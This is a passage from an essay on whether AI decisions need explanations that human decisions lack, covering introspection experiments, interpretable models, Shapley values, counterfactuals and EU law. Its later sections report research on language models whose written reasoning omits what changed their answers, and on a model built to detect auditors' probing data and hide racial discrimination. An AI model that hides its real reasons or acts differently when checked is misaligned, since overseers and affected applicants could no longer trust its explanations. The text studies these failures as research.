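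In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at the answer to a later question. Learning "ocean" with "moon", for example, made them more likely to name Tide when the experimenters asked for a detergent. Across several such pairs, the hints raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

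Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements and usually infer them from common ideas about what causes such judgements. An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, which resembles the work of an allowance office, supports this. Students read a woman's job application and judged her on four points. The experimenters had varied five facts about her, such as how attractive she was and whether she had spilled coffee. The students' reports of how much each fact had influenced them closely matched the guesses of people who had not read the application. The reports bore little relation to the facts' real influence on three of the four judgements. They were accurate only for the students' judgements of her intelligence, probably because people largely agree on which facts show intelligence.

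Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more dramatic failure in 2005, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed at most 26 percent of the swaps, including those they only mentioned suspecting afterwards. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed two of each person's answers to a survey on moral questions, and 69 percent of the 160 people accepted at least one reversal.

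Later work challenges the stronger conclusions. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each participant usually saw only one version of the experiment, and so could not know what a comparison between groups would show. In the detergent experiment, for example, if hints doubled the share of people who gave the expected answer, about half of those who gave it would have done so anyway, and "my mother uses it" may have been a correct explanation for them. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggested that position affected the shoppers only through the order in which they examined the stockings. If so, a shopper who came to the last pair and thought it was the best knitted was reporting her reason correctly.

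Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph trick, but for some choices a trained interviewer first helped people recall in detail how they had chosen. With this help, they noticed the swap in 80 percent of cases. So people can sometimes find out more about their own choices than they usually report.

These challenges show that people sometimes know why they choose. But people still often give confident explanations that are wrong, which is enough for Zerilli and colleagues' argument. A caseworker's explanation of her own decision is probably most reliable when the office has fixed which facts matter, and least reliable when she relies on her impression of an applicant in an interview.

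### Good reasons and real causes

Suppose a caseworker refuses an applicant because he was rude to her, but sincerely believes and writes that she refused him because his earlier illnesses were short. Her statement is false as a causal explanation, but the applicant can still test it as a normative one. He can show that one of those illnesses lasted two years, or argue that past short illnesses are poor evidence of how long this one will last. If he is right, the refusal has lost its justification, whatever actually caused it.

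Giving a reason also commits the caseworker to it. If she pays someone with the same medical history the following week, the first applicant can ask what the difference was. People often try to act consistently with reasons they have given, so a rationalisation may become a fair description of how the caseworker decides. A post hoc explanation of a model doesn't change how the model treats the next applicant.

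*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters in law, since a person's motives are hidden anyway. On this view, a system that produces reasons as good as a person's would meet the legal requirement even though it has no motives.

On this view, an office could use one model to refuse an applicant and a language model to write the justification. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, asks whether it is legal and moral to make justification so easy for officials. The choice-blindness experiments show that people can also justify a result they did not choose, so the danger isn't limited to machines. If the writer, human or not, could have justified paying the applicant equally well, the letter is no evidence that anyone considered whether to pay him. To prevent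 this, the office has to make officials look for reasons before they settle on a result, and change the result if the reasons turn out to be bad. Whether a language model's stated reasons are true of its own workings is a separate question.

A conscientious judge may also be unable to give her full reasons. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) doubts arguments for human judges that rely on their ability to explain their decisions, because judges often experience uncertainty about the norms they should apply. For example, a judge torn between two theories of punishment might choose a sentence that is tolerable under both but defend it in her opinion under only one. The opinion would leave out her doubt, which did much to determine the sentence. A defendant could still appeal against the reasoning in the opinion, but he would not know how close the judge had come to reasoning differently.

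### Institutions ask for reasons because people are opaque

Strandburg (2019) argues in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that the reply "humans are black boxes too" misses the point of asking officials for reasons. Legal systems require reasons because nobody can see into an official's mind and because officials are prone to bias and error. The reasons never had to describe the official's thoughts accurately. Having to explain a decision can make an official notice a gap in her argument, and knowing that critics will read the explanation discourages careless or biased work. An American agency usually has to respond to the main criticisms of a proposed rule and explain why it rejected the alternatives, and a court can overturn the rule if the agency ignored an important factor.

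*When is automated decision making legitimate?* adds that machine learning mostly replaces bureaucracies in high-stakes decisions, rather than individuals who decide as they see fit. The allowance office should therefore compare its model with the whole existing system, which includes written rules, a file, a supervisor and a right of appeal, as well as a caseworker whose thoughts are hidden. If the model removes those protections, the fact that the caseworker's thoughts were also hidden does not justify the loss.

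Zerilli and colleagues doubt that such protections improve decisions much, because groups can be satisfied with any justification, however bad. They cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people were more willing to let an experimenter jump the queue for a photocopier if she gave the empty reason that she had "to make copies". But the empty reason helped only with small favours. When she wanted to copy twenty pages, 24 percent of people agreed whether or not they heard it, and 42 percent agreed when she said she was in a hurry. People seem to pay more attention to a reason when more is at stake, so the experiment gives little support to scepticism about appeals and public hearings.

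Strandburg also points out that the people who run a system need explanations from one another. A court can apply a fixed alcohol limit for drivers without knowing why the limit is where it is. But a judge who may depart from a recommended sentence needs to know the basis for the recommendation to decide sensibly when to do so. A caseworker who may overrule the model has the same problem. If an applicant had an operation last month, the caseworker needs to know whether the score already reflects it, because lowering the estimate further would then count the operation twice. If a colleague had made the estimate, she could ask whether it took the operation into account.

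People who write an ordinary rule can also read it in advance and imagine cases where it would go wrong, which they can't do with an opaque model. Strandburg doesn't rule out the use of such models by offices. Offices can still explain the training data, what the model predicts and how they tested it, and she thinks this is enough for many of the purposes that explanations usually serve.

### Unfamiliar errors and exact tests

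In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants for the sake of argument that models are as transparent as people, but argues that their opacity is more dangerous. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so people know roughly what to expect from them, whereas those in AI systems change quickly and depend on the data and goals that developers give them. Hill mentions the fear that a powerful system might turn the universe into paper clips by following its instructions too literally. A more ordinary worry is that a model could discriminate in a new way that nobody thinks to look for.

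Hill's point about unfamiliar errors applies to the allowance office too. A supervisor knows what mistakes tired or prejudiced caseworkers make, but may not think to check whether a model is refusing everyone whose clinic uses a certain file format. However, familiar prejudices have done enormous harm, so human opacity isn't safe either. Hill's argument shows only that models need closer scrutiny, and some of that could be done by testing them without explaining how they work.

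Everyday reasons are also not enough when a machine malfunctions. Suppose the office's software loses the records of people with two surnames, and the model rejects them for "insufficient medical history". A caseworker might give the same kind of reason, but it doesn't reveal the fault, which an engineer can find only by looking at how the software works.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives three reasons for treating algorithms differently from people. One algorithm can make the same kind of decision in thousands of cases, nobody can cross-examine it as a witness, and people can test it exactly by changing one fact and running it again. Zerilli and colleagues reject the argument from scale because a supreme court's ruling can also affect a whole country. They think the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, whoever decides. They seem right about scale, but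 their argument does not remove the other two differences.

Stewart proposes a right to "counterfactual interrogation". People would have 30 days after a decision against them to request access to the version of the model that made it. They could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their data and see how the score changed, without learning how the model works. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old woman scores 0.42 on a hiring model that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, and the employer has to justify the difference.

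A simple test of this kind has already exposed one hiring system. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its software rejected older applicants. According to the commission, one woman applied with her real date of birth and was rejected, then applied again with a more recent one and got an interview.

People are much harder to test than models, and in that respect they are more opaque. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers almost 5,000 invented CVs and found that those with white-sounding names got about 50 percent more replies than those with Black-sounding names. The study showed a pattern across many employers, but it could not show whether a particular applicant would have got an interview under another name, because an employer who has already read a CV can't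 judge it afresh with the name changed.

Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025 to show that evidence matters more than explanation. Among the cases that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. How well the organisation had explained its decision made almost no difference. But Stewart doesn't claim that access to evidence caused the successes, since people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence and lawyers may never bring weak ones.

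Stewart also coded all the cases alone, and two of the tables give slightly different counts of the claimants who lost. Some of the coding is doubtful. *Twitter v. Taamneh* ended before the parties would have exchanged evidence, and the Supreme Court decided it without relying on the American law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. Yet Stewart counts it among the cases in which the claimants fully examined an algorithm and lost only because of that law. The figures therefore provide little evidence of how many more people would win if they could test the algorithm.

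A test of the model also can't replace the office's reasons. If it showed that an applicant would have been paid had she been ten years older, the office would still have to explain why it is fair to count her age.

### One duty for people and machines

Some philosophers defend a "symmetry thesis", which holds that it makes no difference in itself whether a person or a machine decides. They doubt that any decision is purely automated, because people choose the data and the cut-off and decide to use the system. They also point out that human decisions can be just as opaque to the people they affect. If an overworked doctor phones a patient, tells him he needs heart surgery and hangs up, the patient has as strong a claim to an explanation as he would if a computer had made the decision.

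They base this claim on what people need to run their own lives. People form judgements and make plans for reasons of their own, and they can't do this without some knowledge. Even choosing between a train and a plane requires some idea of what each costs and how long it takes. Lying to people about an important choice prevents them from understanding what they are choosing, and withholding the reasons for an important decision can do the same.

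On this view, a person has a right to an explanation only if the missing knowledge matters to beliefs or goals central to her life and some other person or institution is responsible for providing it. Not knowing that a roundabout is closed usually fails the first condition, and not knowing some undiscovered fact about Higgs particles fails the second, because nobody is withholding it. When both conditions hold, she should get reasons she can assess and dispute, which a page of technical detail about the model would not give her.

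This right is broader than one based on informed self-advocacy, since it can hold between friends or partners as well as against institutions. It may be too broad. A novelist's book can be central to her life, and only the publisher knows why he rejected it, so both conditions seem to hold. Yet a duty to explain could lead him to choose worse books. The symmetry thesis explains why reasons matter to people, but it doesn't settle how much accuracy an institution should give up to provide them.

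The double-standard charge is still partly right. If an office accepts estimates from caseworkers who can't trace how they reached them, it has no good ground for rejecting a model merely because nobody can trace how it reached a result. But that doesn't entitle the office to use the model without giving reasons. Caseworkers already have to state which rule they applied and which facts they relied on, and someone can check whether those reasons are good. If the office can't give reasons that can be checked in the same way for decisions based on the model, it is holding the model to a lower standard than its staff.

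Equal treatment could also mean expecting more of people, so the double-standard argument supports lowering the demands on models only if the present demands on people are high enough. The office could test its caseworkers by giving two of them the same 100 files without telling them, or by giving a caseworker an old file again with only the applicant's name and address changed. If the caseworkers disagreed on many of the files, the applicants would have good reason to complain.

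## Whether explanations of a model's output tell the truth about it

An office that uses an opaque model but still owes applicants reasons will usually rely on a post hoc explanation. The explanation helps the applicant only if it describes the model correctly. An office that can do without an opaque model avoids this problem, so offices should first find out how much less accurate a readable model would be.

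### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She argues that when the data are meaningful facts in a table, such as age and number of convictions, simple methods often predict about as well as complex ones. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a secret scoring tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and which needs more than 130 items of information. A machine-learning program called CORELS found three rules that were about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. They predict no arrest for everyone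 else.

A short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If they get each of 130 entries wrong 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) would contain at least one mistake.

Rudin adds that COMPAS would probably be readable too if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Her work on New York's electricity grid is more relevant to complexity. Her team used several algorithms to predict failures from the same records, and the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by reading the models, noticing faults in the records and correcting them. The most accurate predictors it found this way were simple.

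Short models are hard to find, however. CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce short models took significantly longer to train. Extra computing time is usually less of a problem for an office than extra errors.

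Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), measured the loss of accuracy from using a readable model in two public tasks, predicting which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. In both, the best opaque model was right about 89 percent of the time and the best readable one about 88 percent. The gap was larger when they assumed that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. Of the houses that the opaque model ranked in its top quarter, 85 percent were that expensive, compared with 78 percent for the best readable model. If the allowance office could pay only 250 applicants and faced the same gap, a readable model would send about 18 more allowances to the wrong people. So the office should measure the loss on the decision it has to make.

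Bell and colleagues also asked 336 people who worked in education or property to predict a model's output and name its most important feature. People did about as well with opaque models as with readable ones, though everyone had also received a summary of which features mattered overall. They found the readable models more confusing, and many assumed that the first question in a decision tree, a branching diagram of yes-or-no questions, mattered most even if it didn't. The study shows that people can learn roughly what an opaque model does, which is easier than finding a mistake in it.

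Newer methods have produced similar results. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost, a leading opaque method, on two datasets and fell slightly short on three. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that another interpretable network performed about as well as its opaque counterpart. In both cases the developers tested their own methods, so the results may be somewhat flattering.

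Even a model designed to be readable can be hard to interpret. Many "glass-box" models add up the effects of pairs of features, and anyone can plot each effect on a chart. According to Koike (2026), in *BAM*, these charts are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or compare with what experts know. He restricts every chart to one simple shape. On six datasets, his method was about as accurate as standard models that add up the effects of single features, and nearly as accurate as those that use pairs.

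Agarwal, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, makes a theoretical argument for the other side, proving within a formal framework that every simple classifier can be replaced by a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. The proof doesn't establish how large the improvement is or how to find the better classifier from limited data. But an office that chooses a simple classifier can't assume it loses no fairness or accuracy, even if the loss is too small to matter.

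For data in a table, then, the loss is often around one percentage point. The gap is the same for the allowance office, whose opaque model would make 800 correct decisions and whose interpretable model would make 790. The office would need a good reason to choose the opaque model.

### Who gains from opacity

Decision-makers may have reasons for using an opaque model that don't serve applicants. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that performance and explainability sometimes conflict, but they point out that decision-makers choose the algorithm and so control how opaque it is. They regard public offices, and some private companies, as agents who are supposed to act for the public. An agent can more easily serve its own interests when nobody can check its work. For example, an office that bought a poor model might not want outsiders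 to be able to show how poor it is.

Offices often defend secrecy by arguing that applicants would game a system they understood. Cofone and Strandburg think disclosure creates a serious risk of this only if the model relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the office wants to know, applicants can change that stand-in, the change is worth making, and it doesn't actually make them more eligible. An applicant for a sickness allowance can't change her age or her past illnesses, but she might ask her doctor to use a phrase that improves her result. The office would therefore have a reason to keep the list of phrases secret, but not to hide everything else.

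Cofone and Strandburg are similarly sceptical about trade secrets. Companies argue that they need secrecy to recover the cost of developing a model. But when a government pays a company to build a model, the contract already covers that cost. Cofone and Strandburg would have disclosure start with figures on how the model's errors are distributed, which applicants can't exploit. If the model mostly errs by refusing people who qualify, or errs far more often about one group, the office would have to justify the pattern or disclose more.

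Rudin proposes banning opaque models for some high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. As a milder alternative, she proposes requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This might be enough for the allowance office, because the office would have to say publicly that it had accepted an opaque model to get ten more correct decisions in 1,000.

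### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

Suppose a lender keeps its opaque model and refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 0.40. It refuses an applicant who has a low income and lives in a postcode where many borrowers default. To explain her score, software works out what the model would predict if it knew less about her. In this simplified example, it replaces each missing fact with an average value:

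| Facts the model has | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither income nor postcode | 0.20 |
| Income only | 0.30 |
| Postcode only | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.46 |

Together the two facts raise her risk by 0.26. How much of that comes from her income? If the software adds her income first, the risk rises by 0.10, and her postcode then adds 0.16. If it adds her postcode first, the risk rises by 0.06, and her income then adds 0.20. Shapley attribution averages the two orders:

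- income: (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15
- postcode: (0.16 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.11

The shares add up to the full rise of 0.26. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, and a program called SHAP later made it popular for explaining models. With more features, each one's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the software could add them. Twenty features give more than a million combinations of known and unknown features, so programs often estimate the shares or use shortcuts that work only for certain models.

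These shares could mislead the applicant. Her income alone adds 0.10 to her risk and her postcode alone adds 0.06. A further 0.10 appears only when the model has both, and Shapley's method gives half of this to each. If she subtracts the postcode's share of 0.11 from 0.46, she will conclude that her risk would have been 0.35 with an average postcode, but the table shows that it would have been 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.33, she would wrongly think that her postcode had made no difference to the decision.

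The shares also depend on how the software fills the gaps. Suppose nearly everyone with a low income lives in a poor postcode, but many people with average incomes live there too. Software that takes this into account would fill in a poor postcode for most people with her income. The risk with income alone might then be 0.40, and the risk with postcode alone 0.28. Her income would get a share of 0.19 and her postcode only 0.07, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both calculations are legitimate, but the second makes the lender appear to put much less weight on where she lives.

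### Two true explanations of one refusal

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's data, usually as small as possible, that would have reversed the decision. The lender could truthfully send her either of these:

- "With an average income, you would have got the loan." Her risk would have been 0.26.
- "With an average postcode, you would have got the loan." Her risk would have been 0.30.

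The explanation about income gives her something to aim for, and it might prompt her to check whether the lender recorded her income correctly. The one about her postcode is poor advice, since few people would move house to get a loan. But she learns from it that the lender considers where she lives, and she can object to that or ask a lawyer whether it amounts to discrimination. A lender who would rather not discuss postcodes could send only the explanation about income without saying anything false.

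She would at least learn from the Shapley shares that both facts counted, but not how much either would have to change. So an applicant who wants to do more than improve her finances needs both the shares and several counterfactuals.

These are causal explanations, so none of them shows that the refusal was justified. The software could divide a prediction among its inputs and find changes that would have reversed it even if the lender had trained its model on faulty records or people's star signs. The lender still has to defend its use of postcodes and its cut-off. The counterfactual about income also doesn't show that earning more would make her more likely to repay, because the model has learned only that higher income and repayment go together.

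Rudin thinks counterfactuals generally aren't enough for high-stakes decisions. One of her objections is that the smallest change differs from person to person. Owing $1,000 less may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another, and the model has no data on many of the circumstances that determine this.

### Testing explanations against the model

The counterfactuals in this example are exactly right because they come from running the model again. Many other explanations only approximate the model. Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the model and the office could use it instead. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, one applicant in ten gets an explanation of a decision the model didn't make, and those applicants can't tell that theirs is wrong.

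This argument applies to explanations of a whole model. It doesn't rule out true statements about a single case, but the lender can choose which of them to make.

An explanation can match every output of a model and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the American data she has worked with, so a second model could imitate the first quite well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the first model never used race. She thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The scores may still be unfair to black defendants, but showing that requires a different argument. Rudin would call such formulas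 "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Explanations of image models have a related weakness. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one supposedly explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. Some of the maps barely changed, so they can't have shown much about what the network had learned.

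A dishonest lender could also exploit the way these methods work. LIME, which is widely used, runs a model on many slightly altered versions of an applicant's data and fits a simple formula to the results. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can be trained to detect such artificial data. They built one that discriminated by race when given real people's data but used a harmless feature when it detected artificial data. LIME and SHAP, another such method, often identified the harmless feature as the basis for the model's predictions, so an auditor who relied on them could have approved a racist model.

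Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test an explanation by adding up the effects it gives for each feature and checking whether the total recovers the model's predictions for new cases. It should if the explanation correctly describes how the model uses each feature. They used 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones to test SHAP, LIME and two methods that draw a curve for each feature.

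The best method depended on whether the features were related to one another. When they were unrelated, curves that show the model's average prediction at each value of a feature did slightly better than SHAP. On real data with related features, SHAP did best. This fits the loan example, where a low income and a poor postcode often go together and different methods handle the overlap differently. An office therefore can't choose a method once and rely on it for every model.

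Selbæk and Hammer also deliberately damaged some explanations to test whether existing quality measures would detect the damage. Two measures that reward short or concentrated explanations rated the damaged versions as better. Another failed to detect shuffled values. So a vendor's claim that its explanations score well on a standard measure may mean very little.

Their own test has limits too. It adds up the effects of single features, so it doesn't count information in an explanation about how two features work together. It also measures how much information an explanation contains, not whether an applicant could understand it.

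### Reasons, and grounds for an appeal

*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (Graff, 2025) argues that even an explanation that passes every such test would not tell the applicant the model's reasons. Someone who gives another person's reasons for a decision has to show what counted in favour of it from that person's point of view, and be able to answer further questions about why it did. A loan officer who mentions the postcode can say why she thinks it matters. The explanation software can show that the postcode added 0.11, but neither it nor the model has a view about whether that is a good reason to refuse someone.

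Zerilli and others have defended the idea that these methods reveal a model's reasons. Graff argues in reply that it is better to treat the methods' outputs as causal explanations, because people who take them for reasons may expect too much of them and rely on them too heavily. This seems right, and the applicant can still raise the postcode's 0.11 with the people who built the model.

Even a correct causal explanation may not help an applicant win an appeal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation. An applicant seeking recourse accepts the decision and wants to know what to change, and counterfactuals suit that purpose. An applicant contesting the decision claims it was wrong, so she needs evidence of an error in her own case.

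They prove that common explanations, even combined with sound intuitions about how lending should work, show at most that the model is wrong somewhere near her case. Suppose she learns from a counterfactual explanation that an extra €20 a month would have brought approval. She may reasonably think that two people who differ by €20 should get the same decision. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but its mistake could be approving the person with the extra €20.

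Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement among models that perform equally well. Developers can usually train many such models that differ about particular people. Suppose 100 of them judge the applicant, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve. Either refusal or approval is right on the facts they have. If refusal is right, 30 models are wrong, and if approval is right, 70 are. If the lender picked one of the 100 at random, it would therefore have at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her.

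They count this as grounds for overturning a decision, which seems too strong in this example because most of the equally good models would still refuse her. But it is a good reason for someone to look at her file again.

She has a stronger case if the lender used wrong data. If her income is average but the lender recorded it incorrectly, she can prove the mistake and show that the model would have approved her with the right figure. To do that, she needs to see the data the lender used and test corrected values, much as Stewart proposes.

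She may also have relevant information that the model doesn't use, such as a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that adding information never increases the average error of the best possible prediction. But the lender has no model that includes the contract, so a person has to judge how much it should change the estimate.

All this would cost the lender money and might reveal some of its trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this but argue that a right to contest does little for people who can't get the evidence they need. They doubt that a lender that can't afford to provide this evidence should automate the decision at all. Their argument is persuasive for correcting data, which costs little. Training a hundred models is harder to justify for small loans, although a lender could train them once and use them for all its applicants.

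### When a language model explains itself

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which look much more like a caseworker's letter than a list of shares does. Research from 2025 gives reason for caution about whether those sentences describe what produced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in about 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in about 39 percent. Both models are now old and the rates may differ for their successors, but the results show that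 a fluent explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked again with the two reversed. Some models occasionally answered "yes" both times and wrote a plausible argument for each answer. The rate ranged from about one pair in eight for one small model to almost none for the best.

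In a third study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. Like the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings, the model gave a common explanation for such a result that was false in its own case.

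A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model can't solve the problem without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models which had to work through several steps to use a hint usually wrote those steps down. That is more reassuring for long calculations than for a decision about a loan or an allowance, which a model might reach in a single step before writing a letter to fit it. The office could test such a model by changing only the applicant's postcode and comparing the two letters. If the decision changed and neither letter mentioned postcodes, the letters would have left out the factor that changed it.

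### What European law accepts as an explanation

Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. One of the regulation's introductory notes mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached", but those notes aren't binding, so lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to an explanation. Rudin observed in 2018 that it was also unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model.

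A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough.

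A company that gives a post hoc explanation based on a simpler model that works differently has probably not described the procedure "actually applied". The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. In the loan example, the lender might satisfy this with the explanation about income alone, unless a court decided that leaving out the postcode misrepresented its procedure. The ruling doesn't require the lender to show that counting postcodes is fair.

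A company can't refuse to explain its model's output simply because the model is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more broadly than the Court of Justice has. They argue that it already entitles people to test alternative data and to learn how much the predictions of equally good models differ for them.

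French law requires more of public offices. Since 2016, anyone whose case an office decides with the help of an algorithm can ask how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, which operations it carried out, and how it weighted the factors in their case. This applies even if an official made the final decision. An office that uses a twelve-question points list could answer in one page, but one that uses a neural network would have to rely on something like Shapley shares for the weights, despite the uncertainty about how to calculate them.

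Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person bases on a system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing people's credit and eligibility for public benefits. Someone who thinks such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. *The Right to Explanation* (a 2025 article in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, not Vredenburgh's paper of the same title) describes Article 86 as innovative but criticizes it as weak on enforcement and accountability.

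Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law came into force a week earlier and, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so its date may not have changed. But it depends on the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and if those rules are also postponed, an applicant may be unable to use the right before 2 December 2027.

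## How the presentation of a prediction changes the decision

An explanation can meet the Court of Justice's requirements and still mislead its reader, because people respond to how a result looks as well as to what it means. A label, such as the Public Safety Assessment's flag for violence, can also mislead them.

Suppose a court uses a tool to estimate whether defendants will face a new arrest if they go free before trial. Of every 1,000 defendants, 600 carry a risk of 5 percent, 300 carry a risk of 12 percent, and 100 carry a risk of 25 percent. One defendant belongs to the last group. The judge's screen could truthfully describe him in any of these ways:

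| The screen shows | What the judge can't tell from it |
|---|---|
| High risk | How likely an arrest is, and who decided that this counts as high |
| 25 percent | Whether that is unusual among defendants |
| 75 in 100 people like him will have no new arrest | Whether other defendants are safer still |
| Five times the risk of the lowest group | That the lowest group's risk is only 5 percent |
| Top tenth for risk | Whether even the top tenth is dangerous |

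"High risk" and "five times the risk" suggest that the judge should jail the defendant, while giving the odds in his favor as "75 in 100" suggests that she should release him. With "25 percent", she has to decide whether one in four is too many. She might jail him for being in the "top tenth" if the jail has room for one defendant in ten. But he would still be in the top tenth if everyone's risk fell to a tenth of its present level, which would make his own 2.5 percent.

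The judge also can't work out from any of these descriptions what jailing everyone in the top group would achieve. If all 1,000 defendants went free, there would be 91 new arrests, with 30 in the lowest group, 36 in the middle group and 25 in the top group. Jailing the top group would prevent those 25 arrests, but it would also mean holding 75 people who wouldn't have been arrested again, and the other 66 arrests would still happen. A court with a more accurate model would still have to decide which description to use.

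### Labels, percentages and recommendations

In 2011, Nicholas Scurich and Richard John asked people to decide whether to hold someone in a psychiatric hospital against his will because he might become violent. Those who read that he had a 26 percent probability of violence generally chose to hold him, while those who read that he had a 74 percent probability of no violence generally chose to release him, even though the two figures mean the same thing.

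Professionals are open to similar effects. In a study that Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor published in 2000, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a patient. Among those who read that patients like him had a 20 percent chance of committing an act of violence, 21 percent refused to discharge him, compared with 41 percent among those who read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit one. According to Slovic, "20 out of every 100" makes people picture the violent patients, while a percentage stays abstract.

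A number means little to someone who doesn't know what is normal, so replacing labels with numbers may not help courts. In 2014 Jorge Varela and colleagues asked 211 people who had reported for jury duty to judge a sex offender with either a low or a high score on a common risk tool. Their judgments of the two offenders differed more when they read a category such as "high" than when they read a reoffending rate or a comparison with other offenders. This supports giving jurors some point of comparison, but it doesn't show that the label gave them the right idea of how much the risk differed.

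A screen may also display a recommendation to the judge. Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. Recommendations of lenient bail made judges noticeably more lenient, apart from any effect of the risk estimate itself. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can say they followed official advice if a released defendant commits a violent crime. A recommendation can therefore change a decision without giving the judge any new information about the defendant.

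### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

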